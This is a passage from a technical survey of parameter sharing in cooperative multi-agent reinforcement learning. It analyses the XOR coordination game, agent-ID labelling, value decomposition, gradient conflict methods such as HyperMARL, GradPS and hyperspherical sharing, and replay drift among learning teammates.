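$$\alpha(1-\alpha) + (1-\alpha)\alpha \;=\; 2\alpha(1-\alpha) \;=\; \tfrac12 - 2\big(\alpha-\tfrac12\big)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac12$$

The best shared policy is a coin toss, which earns 0.5, and a deterministic shared policy earns 0. A larger network or longer training can't raise the 0.5 limit. Neither can a random signal that both agents see, because after seeing it they still choose each action with the same probability as each other.

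If the agents have separate probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected reward is $\tfrac12 - 2(p-\tfrac12)(q-\tfrac12)$. Sharing a policy forces $p = q$, so the product is never negative and the expected reward cannot exceed $\tfrac12$. With separate policies, one probability can be above $\tfrac12$ and the other below it, and the expected reward can rise to 1. Fu and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training with separate policies can find such a solution.

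The formula also shows that changing one agent alone achieves nothing, because if $q$ stays at one half, the reward is 0.5 whatever $p$ is. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, prove a general version for teams of interchangeable agents with a common reward. Once a shared policy is at a local optimum, no single agent can improve the team's reward by deviating. A designer who then fine-tunes one agent separately will gain nothing, and has to retrain at least two. In the XOR game, the coin-toss solution is also fragile once the agents are separate, because if one agent favors an action even slightly, the other has a reason to prefer the opposite action.

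With more agents, the loss can be far greater. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider an even number $n$ of agents who each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents play 0 and the second half play 1, or the other way round, and nothing otherwise. If every agent plays 0 with probability $\theta$, the expected reward is

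$$J(\theta) = 2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2} \;\le\; \frac{2}{2^n}$$

The maximum is again at $\theta = \tfrac12$. Separate policies can earn 1, so the best shared policy earns 0.5 of the optimum with two agents, 0.125 with four and about 0.002 with ten.

This game is an extreme case because, with ten agents, only 2 of the 1,024 joint actions earn a reward. The reward depends on which agents play 0, not just on how many do. If any five-to-five split earned 1, agents that chose by tossing coins would succeed about 25% of the time (252 of the 1,024 joint actions).

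### One Q-table for both agents

These proofs bound the reward a shared policy can earn, but they don't describe how a Q-learner behaves. The following example is an original calculation, not a published result.

Two agents play the XOR game repeatedly and share one Q-table with two entries, $Q(1)$ and $Q(2)$. Each round is an episode, so there is no future reward to add. Both agents use ε-greedy exploration with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and action 1 currently has the higher value. Half of the random actions are also action 1, so each agent plays action 1 with probability 0.95 and action 2 with probability 0.05.

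An agent that plays action 1 earns a reward only if its partner plays action 2, so action 1 is worth 0.05, while action 2 is worth 0.95. The table's estimates move correctly toward these values until $Q(2)$ overtakes $Q(1)$, and both agents switch to action 2 in the same step. Now action 2 is worth 0.05 and action 1 is worth 0.95, so the problem repeats. Before and after the switch, the agents' actions differ with probability $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.095$, far below the 0.5 they would achieve if each chose by coin toss.

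The size of the swings depends on the learning rate. If the agents re-estimate both values thoroughly before each switch, the table jumps between (0.05, 0.95) and (0.95, 0.05). With a small learning rate, the values never get that far, because the agents switch when the values cross, and the values then start moving back towards each other. Eventually the values stay close together, with each action ahead about half the time.

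Suppose both values are near some number $q$. An agent chooses the leading action 95% of the time, which moves that action's value towards 0.05. It chooses the other action 5% of the time, which moves that value towards 0.95. Since each action leads half the time, the average pull on either value is proportional to

$$\tfrac12\big[\,0.95\,(0.05-q) + 0.05\,(0.95-q)\,\big] = \tfrac12\,(0.095 - q)$$

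The pull is zero at $q = 0.095$, the reward the agents actually earn, so slow averaging leaves the values of the two actions nearly tied there. If the learner trained on both actions equally often, the values would tie at 0.5 instead.

Under ε-greedy exploration, each agent chooses the leading action 95% of the time even when the action values differ by only 0.001. Their reward stays at 0.095, and without exploration it falls to 0. Under softmax exploration, a near tie makes both agents choose almost at random, so they earn about 0.5.

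### Two separate Q-tables

Separate tables have a stable solution. Suppose agent A favours action 1 and agent B favours action 2. With the same exploration, A learns that action 1 is worth 0.95 and action 2 is worth 0.05, while B learns the reverse, so each agent keeps its preference. The agents choose different actions with probability $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, and with probability 1 once exploration stops.

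Separate tables don't guarantee that the agents will learn to choose different actions. If both tables start by favouring action 1, each agent finds action 2 more valuable, and they can switch back and forth together as the shared pair does. If the two tables had identical values and received identical average updates, they would stay identical.

When the agents have separate tables, chance breaks the symmetry between them. Suppose both tables start with 0.4 for action 1 and 0.3 for action 2, and the learning rate is 0.5. In one round, A happens to explore action 2 while B plays action 1, so both earn 1. A's value for action 2 rises to 0.65 and overtakes its value for action 1. B's value for action 1 rises to 0.7, so B still prefers action 1, and the agents have found the solution. If they share a table, the same round raises $Q(1)$ to 0.7 and $Q(2)$ to 0.65. Both agents still prefer action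 1, and their greedy choices can never differ because they use the same values.

Large simultaneous updates can still make separate learners perform worse. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the team earns 2 if the actions differ, 0 if both agents play 0, and −1 if both play 1. Suppose each agent plays 0 more than 60% of the time, and both then switch to the best reply to the other's old policy. Both choose 1, and the team earns −1, the lowest payoff. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by updating the agents one after another. The first agent would switch to 1, the second would reply to that new policy by playing 0, and the team would earn 2.

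Too much exploration can also remove the benefit of separate tables. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) analyses two separate softmax Q-learners in the limit of very small updates, where learning always settles at a rest point. Games that reward different actions can have three rest points, but only one remains above a critical exploration rate. Putting the XOR payoffs into the paper's equations gives a critical temperature of 0.5. Above this temperature, both agents end up choosing at random and earn 0.5, no more than a shared policy earns. Below it, a small difference between the agents grows until they specialise. At a temperature of 0.2, each plays its own preferred action with probability 0.993, and the team earns about 0.986.

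### Adding the agent's number

The usual solution to the XOR game is full sharing with agent ID. In a table, this gives each agent its own row of values, $Q(i,a)$, which is the same as having two separate tables. The agents can now specialise, but which agent takes which action is still left to chance.

Terry and colleagues proved that a single policy that receives each agent's label can express any set of individual policies. Their proof needs the label only where the agents' observations overlap. When agents have observations or action sets of different sizes, padding them to a common size lets one network handle them all.

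Terry and colleagues say the result allows convergence to optimal policies, but their proof does not show this because it includes no learning algorithm. Their statement about each agent's optimal policy also needs care in the XOR game, where neither agent has a best action until the other's is known. The labelled policy has to reproduce a pair of different actions, such as "agent 1 plays 1 and agent 2 plays 2".

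Learning such a pair may be harder in a network than in a table, because an update for one agent can also change the other's values. Tessera and colleagues test labelled networks on a repeated Specialisation game, which rewards different actions, and a repeated Synchronisation game, which rewards matching ones.

Often, though, the label is enough for agents sharing a network to learn different actions. Fu and colleagues built a grid-world version of the XOR game in which two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and must swap places. Only one can cross at a time, so the other has to step aside, and the situation looks the same from both ends. Policy-gradient learners reached the best possible score, −0.48, with separate networks and with a labelled shared network, while a shared network without labels scored −0.64, averaged over three runs.

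Their StarCraft results are less uniform. When five identical marines fought six, a shared policy won 89% of battles with the label and 35% without it, and separate policies won 44%. On MMM2, which mixes three types of unit, the label made almost no difference (91% against 92%), and separate policies won only 13%. The label is presumably more useful for identical marines because their observations differ less.

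### Value decomposition and the XOR payoffs

Value decomposition methods such as VDN and QMIX require the agents' separate best choices to form the best joint choice. Fu and colleagues prove that no method with this requirement can represent the payoffs of the XOR game, whether or not the local networks share weights.

Suppose agent 1's local value is higher for action 1. Then agent 1 plays 1 in every joint action that the method ranks as best. The method must therefore rate the joint action (2, 1) as inferior, although it pays just as much as (1, 2). The same argument applies to any other strict preference, by either agent. If neither agent has a preference, all four joint actions count as best, including the two that pay nothing. For VDN, simple addition shows the contradiction:

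$$\big[Q_1(1)+Q_2(2)\big] + \big[Q_1(2)+Q_2(1)\big] = \big[Q_1(1)+Q_2(1)\big] + \big[Q_1(2)+Q_2(2)\big]$$

Both sides contain the same four terms, but the payoffs they should represent sum to 2 on the left and 0 on the right.

However, the agents can act well without the right value for every joint action. They only need one of the two best joint actions to have the highest value. One example is VDN with separate local values, where $Q_1(1) = Q_2(2) = 0.5$ and $Q_1(2) = Q_2(1) = -0.5$. The last column below shows how often each joint action occurs when the agents act on these values with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

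| Joint action | True payoff | VDN's value | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 90.25% |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 4.75% |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 4.75% |
| (2, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0.25% |

The only wrong value belongs to a joint action that the agents almost never try, and their greedy choices earn 1.

Fu and colleagues' experiments support this. They tested VDN, QMIX and QPLEX, which can represent more payoff structures than the other two. When the methods trained on all four joint actions equally often, none fitted the payoffs exactly. When the methods gathered their own data with ε-greedy exploration, all three estimated the value of one optimal joint action at about 1, though some of their other estimates could be far off. The main text's claim that value-decomposition algorithms fundamentally fail to converge on this game is too strong, given this result in the appendix.

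Full sharing without an ID rules out the optimal joint action. If both agents have the same local values and strictly prefer one action, they both choose it, and greedy play earns 0. This problem could also affect the bridge game, where QMIX scored −1.18 and QPLEX −1.48. Fu and colleagues attribute these scores to the limits of decomposition, but they report only one version of each method. They don't compare shared and separate local networks, so sharing may be part of the cause.

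### Which tasks need different behaviour

Few tasks punish identical behaviour as severely as the XOR game. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, work out which team rewards give diverse agents an advantage. In their model, $N$ agents divide their effort among $M$ tasks, and agent $i$ gives effort $r_{ij}$ to task $j$, up to a total of 1. An inner function $T$ turns the efforts on one task into a score, and an outer function $U$ combines the scores:

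$$R = U\big(T(r_{11},\dots,r_{N1}),\;\dots,\;T(r_{1M},\dots,r_{NM})\big)$$

Neither function's output depends on which agent or task an input comes from, and neither output decreases when an input increases. The gain from diversity, $\Delta R$, is the best reward when agents may divide their effort differently from one another, minus the best reward when they must all divide it the same way.

Whether diversity helps depends largely on how $T$ changes when the total effort on a task stays fixed but is distributed differently among the agents. If a less even distribution always raises the score, $T$ is strictly Schur-convex. Diversity then helps as long as $U$ rises with every task score, unless identical agents can already do best by putting all their effort into a single task. If a more even distribution never lowers the score, $T$ is Schur-concave and diversity doesn't help, because in any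 allocation the total effort on each task can be divided equally among the agents, which makes them behave identically without lowering any score.

The table shows the gains for four agents and four tasks when $T$ and $U$ are the minimum, mean or maximum. The first number applies if agents can split their effort, and the second if each must choose a single task.

| Outer function $U$ | $T$ = min | $T$ = mean | $T$ = max |
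|---|---|---|---|
| min | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.25 | 0.75 / 1 |
| mean | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| max | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The gain is largest when one agent is enough for each task ($T$ = max) but every task must be covered ($U$ = min). The XOR game has this form, with two agents and each action counting as a task. Its gain is 1, because identical agents with fixed choices always leave one task uncovered. The comparison excludes the coin-toss policy, which would recover half of this gain on average.

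Acting differently doesn't help agents in a team version of Colonel Blotto, where commanders distribute troops over several battlefields against a fixed opponent. Only the total force on each battlefield counts, so the commanders can do just as well by all using the same distribution. Acting differently does help in level-based foraging when one agent can collect an item alone, because identical agents would all go to the same item.

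Amir and colleagues also trained policy-gradient agents with shared and separate networks. In a game of tag with two chasers and two escapees, separate networks had an advantage of 3.47 ± 0.23 over a shared one when the reward required a chaser to catch each escapee. The theory also predicts an advantage when the reward is averaged over the escapees, but the measured gain of 0.36 ± 1.44 was too variable to confirm it.

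Agents can share a network even when a task requires them to behave differently. In another of their experiments, agents had to cover separate goals, and separate networks did better at first. The advantage shrank as the agents' sensing range increased, because agents with the same weights could detect one another and head for different goals. Agents in different places also see different surroundings in the foraging experiments by Christianos and colleagues, which may be why full sharing did nearly as well as separate networks there.

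Emmons and colleagues generated common-reward games with two to five players and two to five actions to see roughly how often identical behaviour is a handicap. When the payoffs were random, the best shared policy they found involved randomising in 36% to 60% of the games, depending on the number of players and actions. In coordination games, where the highest payoffs go to matching actions, it never did. When the shared policy did randomise, several agents could improve on it by making small, different changes together.

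A shared policy can be nearly optimal even when the agents would do best by taking different actions. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, ten robots earn 1 if all play $a$, slightly more if exactly one plays $b$ and the other nine play $c$, and 0 otherwise. If they share a policy that randomises between $b$ and $c$, they get the higher reward at most 39% of the time. The best shared policy is therefore to always play $a$, which earns almost the optimum.

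An environment's transitions, as well as its reward function, can require agents to behave differently. On Fu and colleagues' bridge, each agent's penalty depends on its distance from its own goal, but the narrow crossing forces one agent to wait. Amir and colleagues test only the reward, so they leave open when transitions create such a need.

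## Conflicting gradients when the network is told which agent is acting

Labelling the agents lets a shared network behave differently for each one, but the labelled network still performed far worse than separate networks on the particle task with five colours. Tessera and colleagues studied this kind of failure in two small games. They trained the agents with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them.

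Both games have $n$ agents and $n$ actions. In the Specialisation game, if $k$ agents pick the same action, each of them earns $1/k$. In the Synchronisation game, each of them earns $1/(n-k+1)$, which reaches 1 only when all $n$ agents pick the same action. An episode lasts ten rounds, and before each round every agent sees all the agents' actions from the previous round. The table shows rewards after training, averaged over ten runs. The last column gives the expected reward of agents that pick their actions uniformly at random, and is not from the paper.

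| Game | Agents | Separate networks | Full sharing with agent ID | Full sharing | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | 2 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Specialisation | 4 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Specialisation | 8 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Specialisation | 16 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Synchronisation | 2 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Synchronisation | 4 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
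| Synchronisation | 8 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Synchronisation | 16 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

Tessera and colleagues conclude that neither separate nor fully shared policies do best in both games. But with 16 agents, the separate networks score what random choice would earn in both games (the random column), so they may not have learned to specialise at all. Agents that start from different random weights tend to favour different actions even without learning. The separate networks were also tiny, with about 1,100 weights and only four hidden units each, because the experiment roughly matched the total number of weights across designs.

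The same comparison makes the labelled network's failure in the Specialisation game look worse. When $k$ agents choose the same action, each earns $1/k$ and their rewards add up to 1, so the team's total reward equals the number of different actions chosen. A score of 0.13 with 16 agents therefore means that the labelled agents used about two different actions, compared with one for the unlabelled agents. The unlabelled network could have scored 0.64 by choosing actions at random, so either training made its policy deterministic or the evaluation used each policy's most likely action.

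In a one-shot version of the Specialisation game, where there is no previous round to observe and the label is the only input, the labelled network stayed near the optimum in teams of up to 32 agents. It failed only when it also had to process an observation.

### How the observation creates conflict

To measure the conflict between two agents, Tessera and colleagues compute the cosine of the angle between their gradients on the shared weights:

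$$\cos(g_i,g_j) = \frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means the two agents' gradients point in the same direction. At 0 the gradients are orthogonal, and a small step that reduces one agent's loss leaves the other's almost unchanged. If the cosine is negative, that step increases the other agent's loss. In the repeated Specialisation game, the labelled network's gradients had negative cosines.

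They then removed the observation, so the policy received only the agent's number. This version outperformed the ordinary labelled network for every number of agents they tried, and its gradients were nearly orthogonal.

The arithmetic of a network's first layer suggests why. For a single sample, the gradient of the first-layer weights is the product of the input vector $x$ and an error signal $d$ that comes back from the later layers. The overlap between two agents' gradients in that layer is therefore

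$$g_i\cdot g_j = (d_i\cdot d_j)\,(x_i\cdot x_j)$$

In the 16-agent game, the published weight counts fit an observation of 256 numbers, with a one-hot code for each agent's previous action. Sixteen of these inputs are 1, and they are the same 16 for every agent. The label adds one more active input, which differs between agents. So $x_i\cdot x_j$ is 16 for two different agents and 17 for an agent with itself, and the cosine between two agents' inputs is 0.94. If the agents need different actions, their error signals can point in opposing directions, and their first-layer gradients then oppose each other almost as strongly because the inputs are so similar. With two agents, the cosine is only 0.67. If the label is the only input, the cosine is zero and the agents' first-layer gradients cannot overlap, though their gradients in later layers still can.

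A Q-network that reads the same inputs has the same problem, because how agent $i$'s experience affects agent $j$'s values also depends on the overlap between two gradients. Suppose action 1 is worth 1 to agent A and 0 to agent B in the same situation, and the network predicts 0.5 for both. The temporal-difference errors are +0.5 and −0.5. On most weights the two updates nearly cancel, so these weights barely move the predictions from 0.5, even though that value is wrong for both agents. Only the weights on the two label inputs still get a clear update, so they alone have to separate the predictions for the two agents.

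However, removing the observation changes more than the gradient conflict. It also cuts the network from 18,512 weights to 2,128 at 16 agents, and the policy no longer has to learn a response to each possible previous round. Tessera and colleagues point out that the gain also appears with two and four agents, where the observations are small, so input size can't be the only cause. Discarding the observation does no harm in this game because the best joint policy is a fixed assignment of actions, but doing so would be useless in most tasks.

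### Generating a separate set of weights for each agent

HyperMARL, the method Tessera and colleagues propose, moves the agent's label from the policy network's input to a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork $h_\psi$ takes a vector $e^i$ that identifies agent $i$ and outputs a complete set of policy weights, $\theta^i = h_\psi(e^i)$. A policy network with these weights then takes the observation and chooses the action. The agents share $\psi$, and training adjusts $\psi$ instead of adjusting each $\theta^i$ directly.

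By the chain rule, the gradient of the expected return $J$ splits into two factors for each agent:

$$\nabla_\psi J = \sum_i D_i Z_i, \qquad D_i = \nabla_\psi h_\psi(e^i), \qquad Z_i = \mathbb{E}\big[A\;\nabla_{\theta^i}\log \pi_{\theta^i}(a_i\mid h_i)\big]$$

The advantage $A$ is how much better the agents' joint action turned out than expected. $Z_i$ is the ordinary policy gradient for agent $i$'s own weights, averaged over its experience. $D_i$ translates that gradient into a change in the hypernetwork. It depends only on the agent's vector and the current $\psi$, so noise in the observations enters only through $Z_i$. In an ordinary labelled network, by contrast, every sample's gradient depends on the observation and the label together.

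Factoring the gradient does not guarantee that conflict disappears. The simplest version of HyperMARL shows what it does achieve. There the hypernetwork is linear, and $\theta^i = W_i + b$, where $W_i$ is a row of weights used only by agent $i$ and $b$ is common to all. A plain gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weights of agent $i$ by

$$\Delta\theta^i = \eta\Big(2Z_i + \sum_{k\neq i} Z_k\Big)$$

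Agent $i$'s experience counts twice in the update to $\theta^i$ and every other agent's counts once, so the other agents can still push $\theta^i$ in a direction that suits them. But the difference between two agents' weights changes by $\eta(Z_i - Z_j)$, as it would with separate networks, so their weights can diverge while each agent still learns from the others' experience. If we drop $b$, the agents are fully separate.

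The linear version needs a row of weights for each agent. A second version uses a small multilayer network instead and learns the identifying vectors during training. When there are few agents, this version has more weights than either a shared network or separate networks, but each added agent requires only one more short vector. Unlike the linear version, it doesn't guarantee that different agents get different weights. In a navigation task, the learned vectors moved closer together when all the agents had the same goal and stayed nearly orthogonal when each had its own.

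### Results in 22 scenarios

The main tests cover 22 scenarios with 2 to 30 agents, mostly using the actor-critic method MAPPO and its independent counterpart, IPPO. In Dispersion, four agents have to collect different pieces of food. Separate networks and both versions of HyperMARL reached the best policy, but the labelled shared network did not, even with twice as many training steps. It also failed to reach that policy when Tessera and colleagues enlarged it to HyperMARL's total number of weights, which agrees with the scaled-up network test by Christianos and colleagues.

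A more direct test of the mechanism keeps the hypernetwork but feeds it the observation along with the agent's vector, which mixes the two again. This lowered performance on Dispersion and on a simulated humanoid whose 17 joints are separate agents. HyperMARL's gradients on Dispersion also varied less between samples than the labelled network's. Together, these results are good evidence that mixing the two inputs harms learning, and neither result depends on discarding the observation.

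On the particle task with 30 agents in five equal groups, the labelled network scored −835, compared with −403 for separate networks, −422 for selective sharing and −418 for HyperMARL. The labelled network's scores varied widely between runs, with a 95% confidence interval from −1,446 to −534. HyperMARL did about as well as the methods that give agents or groups their own weights, without having to identify the groups first.

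In the navigation task, where agents earn reward for getting closer to a goal, the labelled network remained competitive with two and four agents even when each had its own goal. Tessera and colleagues think the steady rewards helped. HyperMARL performed best with eight agents.

In SMAX, a set of StarCraft-style battles where similar behaviour works well, HyperMARL did about as well as a shared network, but its performance was sensitive to its settings. In a battle with 20 agents, the shared network won 42% of the time at the highest of three learning rates. At the same learning rate, HyperMARL with one hidden layer of 64 units in its hypernetwork won 38% when the identifying vectors had 4 entries and 12% when they had 64. Tessera and colleagues suggest that short vectors make it easier for agents to learn similar behaviour.

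None of these learners is a deep Q-network. The closest comparison uses MATD3, an actor-critic method with Q-value critics and a replay buffer, on four simulated robots. HyperMARL did about as well as Kaleidoscope, a subnetwork method that also used five critics and an extra loss to encourage diversity. The comparison didn't include a shared actor that was told which agent was acting, so it can't show whether the interference also appears when agents learn from replayed data.

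### Neurons whose updates cancel

Gradient conflict can affect some parts of the network more than others. In *GradPS*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace it to individual neurons, and they call a neuron futile if conflicts among the agents' gradients cancel its update. Such a neuron can stay almost unchanged even when each agent could lower its own loss by changing the neuron in a different direction.

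Suppose four agents' gradients for one weight are 3, 2, −2 and −3. They sum to zero, so the weight does not move. GradPS makes several copies of a futile neuron during training and assigns each copy to a group of agents whose gradients conflict little. The first two agents would use one copy, with a gradient of 5, and the other two would use another, with a gradient of −5. The agents in each group still pool their experience, and all four still share the neurons that haven't been split.

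Unlike selective sharing, GradPS splits a neuron only where conflict has appeared, so two agents can share most of the network and differ in only a few neurons. Qin and colleagues report that it learned diverse policies and performed well across their experiments. Tessera and colleagues note that it needs a threshold for acceptable conflict and a preset number of groups.

The example with agents A and B above shows how a shared Q-network could also have futile neurons. Cloning such a neuron would let A's copy raise the value while B's copy lowers it.

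Gradients in Q-learning can also conflict when agents don't share a network. *Gradient-Protected Value Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Dou and colleagues, 2026) studies conflict between samples of different joint actions. For example, this conflict occurs with VDN in the XOR game when each agent has its own local network and the predicted value of every joint action is 0.5. The update raises agent 1's value for action 1 when the agents play (1, 2) and earn 1, but lowers it when they play (1, 1) and earn 0.

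Hou and colleagues' method looks for the best joint actions in groups of similar states and gives other joint actions less weight in the loss. It also adds a bonus for exploring rarely visited situations. They report faster convergence and more stable training than with leading value-decomposition methods. If the method improves a shared VDN or QMIX network, that alone doesn't show that the agents were interfering with one another, because the method might help separate networks just as much.

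### Do the gradients really oppose each other?

Two agents' gradients may agree a good deal even when the cosine between them is negative. *HPS*, a 2026 paper on hyperspherical parameter sharing, splits each gradient into a radial part, which changes the length of the current weight vector, and a tangential part, which turns it. The tangential parts largely agreed across agents, but the radial parts differed substantially.

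Suppose a neuron has weight vector (1, 0), and two agents call for changes of (2, 1) and (−2, 1). The changes have the same upward component, which turns the vector, and differ only in the component that changes its length. Their cosine is still −0.6, which looks like a serious conflict. For a neuron without a bias term, a longer weight vector means a stronger response to the same pattern of inputs. The agents may therefore need to detect the same things but give them different importance.

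The proposed remedy keeps the shared weight vectors at a fixed length, so training changes only their direction, and generates separate scale factors for each agent. In multi-agent tests on two sets of StarCraft battles, pursuit, and a group of simulated robot tasks, this significantly outperformed leading methods. The result is also a reason against splitting the network into parts for different agents, since that would discard the updates on which the agents agree.

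Tessera and colleagues did not separate the gradients this way, so their negative cosines could come from either part. The tasks may matter too. In the Specialisation game, agents must act differently after the same observation, whereas two units in a StarCraft battle probably need similar information about nearby enemies even if they respond with different strength.

Another common remedy changes the gradients and leaves the network fully shared. PCGrad, which *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes as one inspiration for its own method, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before combining them. If $g_1\cdot g_2$ is negative, it replaces $g_1$ with

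$$\tilde g_1 = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2$$

and treats $g_2$ in the same way. For the two agents above, the adjusted changes are (0.8, 1.6) and (−0.8, 1.6), and their average is (0, 1.6). An ordinary average would be (0, 1). PCGrad thus speeds up the part on which the agents agree, but it can't make the vector longer for one agent and shorter for the other. For that, the agents need at least some weights or scale factors of their own.

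### Dilution among unrelated gradients

A third possibility is that the gradients are mostly independent of one another. Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung (2026) found this in *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?*, which studies tasks where a single controller acts in an environment that passes through a known series of phases. They used PPO, another policy-gradient method, to compare separate policies for each phase with a shared policy that receives the phase number as a one-hot input, much as a shared multi-agent network receives an agent's number.

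In the main task, the controller steers two high-altitude platforms that provide communications coverage, and the areas of highest demand change from phase to phase. With 20 phases of 500 steps and 5 million training steps, separate policies earned a reward of 43.33 per step and the shared policy earned 26.16. Training for 20 million steps raised these to 46.72 and 30.10 but did not close the gap, and neither did using wider and deeper shared networks.

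Loussouarn and colleagues then compared the gradient for each phase with the combined update. If $M$ gradients are orthogonal and each has length $C$, their average has length $C/\sqrt M$, and its cosine with any one of them is

$$\cos(g_m,g) = \frac{C^2/M}{C\cdot C/\sqrt M} = \frac{1}{\sqrt M}$$

The measured values were close to this formula.

| Phases | Average cosine, one phase with the shared update | $1/\sqrt M$ | Average cosine between two phases |
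|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.707 | −0.053 |
| 5 | 0.399 | 0.447 | −0.012 |
| 10 | 0.264 | 0.316 | 0.000 |
| 20 | 0.195 | 0.224 | 0.002 |

Between 46% and 60% of the pairs had negative cosines, but the positive and negative cosines roughly cancelled, and the combined update pointed against the gradients of at most 2% of phases. Loussouarn and colleagues call this gradient dilution, meaning that the shared update is spread over many unrelated directions, so little of it helps any one phase. Counting negative pairs can mislead because a phase gets worse only if the combined update points against its own gradient, and its own contribution to that update always helps it.

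There was little gradient conflict for gradient surgery to remove in this setting. PCGrad raised the shared policy's score from 25.54 to 28.87, which closed less than a fifth of the gap to the separate policies' score of 43.33. CAGrad, a related method that searches for a compromise among the gradients, reached 28.05.

Dilution describes the measurements well, but it may not explain the performance gap. With $M$ orthogonal gradients, each shared update gives a phase about $1/M$ of the progress that its own full gradient would. But for the same total experience, the shared policy makes about $M$ times as many updates as each separate policy. In plain gradient descent these effects roughly cancel, so something else must make the shared policy perform worse.

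One possible explanation is forgetting. The shared policy trained on batches of 2,048 consecutive steps from each of eight copies of the environment. If all the copies started in the first phase, each batch covered only four or five of the 20 phases, and the policy could lose skills it had learned in earlier phases before those phases came round again. The gradient measurements would not reveal this because they used equal amounts of data from every phase. Agents that act at the same time all contribute to the same batches, so a multi-agent network would not have this problem.

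The shared network also performed poorly when Loussouarn and colleagues trained it to copy the 20 separate policies. It scored only 12.95, and a larger network scored 27.73. The shared network therefore had trouble learning the combined behaviour even from good examples.

Two other papers on single policies report different amounts of gradient conflict. *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports persistent opposition between phases of behaviour such as exploring and interacting. Its conflict score averages the size of the negative cosines between gradients and counts positive ones as zero, so nearly orthogonal gradients would score close to zero. For a single shared policy, the score settled around 0.45. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) finds mostly orthogonal gradients when one model learns several domains, such as mathematics and question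 answering, with conflict concentrated in a few parts of the network. An average over all the weights could miss the local conflict that GradPS targets.

The evidence from several agents points to opposing gradients in the labelled networks of Tessera and colleagues and to disagreement over scale in *HPS*. The evidence for dilution comes from a single controller. These findings are compatible, because tasks differ in how much their agents or phases have in common, but each problem needs a different fix. Removing conflict won't help much if the gradients are merely unrelated, and separate networks give up more sharing than necessary if agents disagree only about scale.

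### What subnetwork methods leave shared

Pruning is another way to divide a network. It normally removes weights to make a network smaller, but in multi-agent learning it can switch off different weights for different agents, so that each agent uses its own subnetwork. *Kaleidoscope* (Li, Pan and Zhang, 2024) keeps one common set of weights and learns a mask for each agent that determines which weights the agent uses. *Adaptive Parameter Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2023) instead maps each type of agent to its own region of a shared network. Its method, AdaPS, combines such masks with clustering.

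| Method | What remains shared | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharing with agent ID | All weights except those on the label inputs | One set of label weights per agent |
| HyperMARL | The hypernetwork | The identifying vector and the weights generated from it |
| GradPS | Neurons that have not been split | Copies of futile neurons, one per group of agents |
| Hyperspherical sharing | The direction of the weight vectors | Scale factors for each agent |
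| Kaleidoscope | One common set of weights | A learned mask for each agent |
| AdaPS | A subnetwork within each type of agent | The region of the network used by each type |

A mask prevents conflict only on the weights it switches off. If two agents each keep a random half of the network, they share about a quarter of the weights, and their gradients can still conflict there. Reducing the overlap limits conflict, but each agent then learns less from the other's experience. With no overlap, the agents in effect have separate networks.

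Even without masks, agents in a shared network may rely on different neurons. *PRIME* (2026) examines a MAPPO network shared by three drones that provide emergency communications, and counts the neurons that are dormant, meaning nearly inactive. Dormant neurons barely respond to their inputs, whereas futile neurons may respond strongly and still receive no net update. In the policy's first layer, between 35% and 55% of neurons were dormant for each drone, but which ones depended on whose observations the network was processing. At every checkpoint, a test based on one drone's observations would have picked different neurons to reset than a test based on another's. Resetting or pruning neurons based on one agent's activity could therefore disrupt neurons that its teammates rely on.

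## Replay and drift while teammates are still learning

Most of the learners in the last section trained on fresh data, but a deep Q-learner also replays old transitions. When several agents learn at once, a stored reward and next observation reflect what the teammates did at the time, and the teammates have changed since. The buffer can therefore contain contradictory targets for the same observation and action, even though the rules of the game are the same.

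### A small example

Suppose two hunters each choose between a hare and a stag. A hare is worth 0.6, and a hunter can catch one alone. The stag is worth 1 to each hunter if both go after it, and 0 to a hunter who goes alone. Early in training, hunter B goes for the stag 10% of the time, and later 80% of the time. The expected value of going for the stag therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.8 for hunter A, who should now prefer it to the hare. But if half of A's stored stag hunts come from each period, the network learns an average value of 0.45 for the stag, and A stays with the hare.

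New data can take a long time to correct this. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a hunter that prefers hares goes for the stag only 5% of the time, compared with half the time when it acted at random, so most of the stag hunts in the buffer are old. Recent transitions have to fill about 96% of the buffer before the average passes 0.6.

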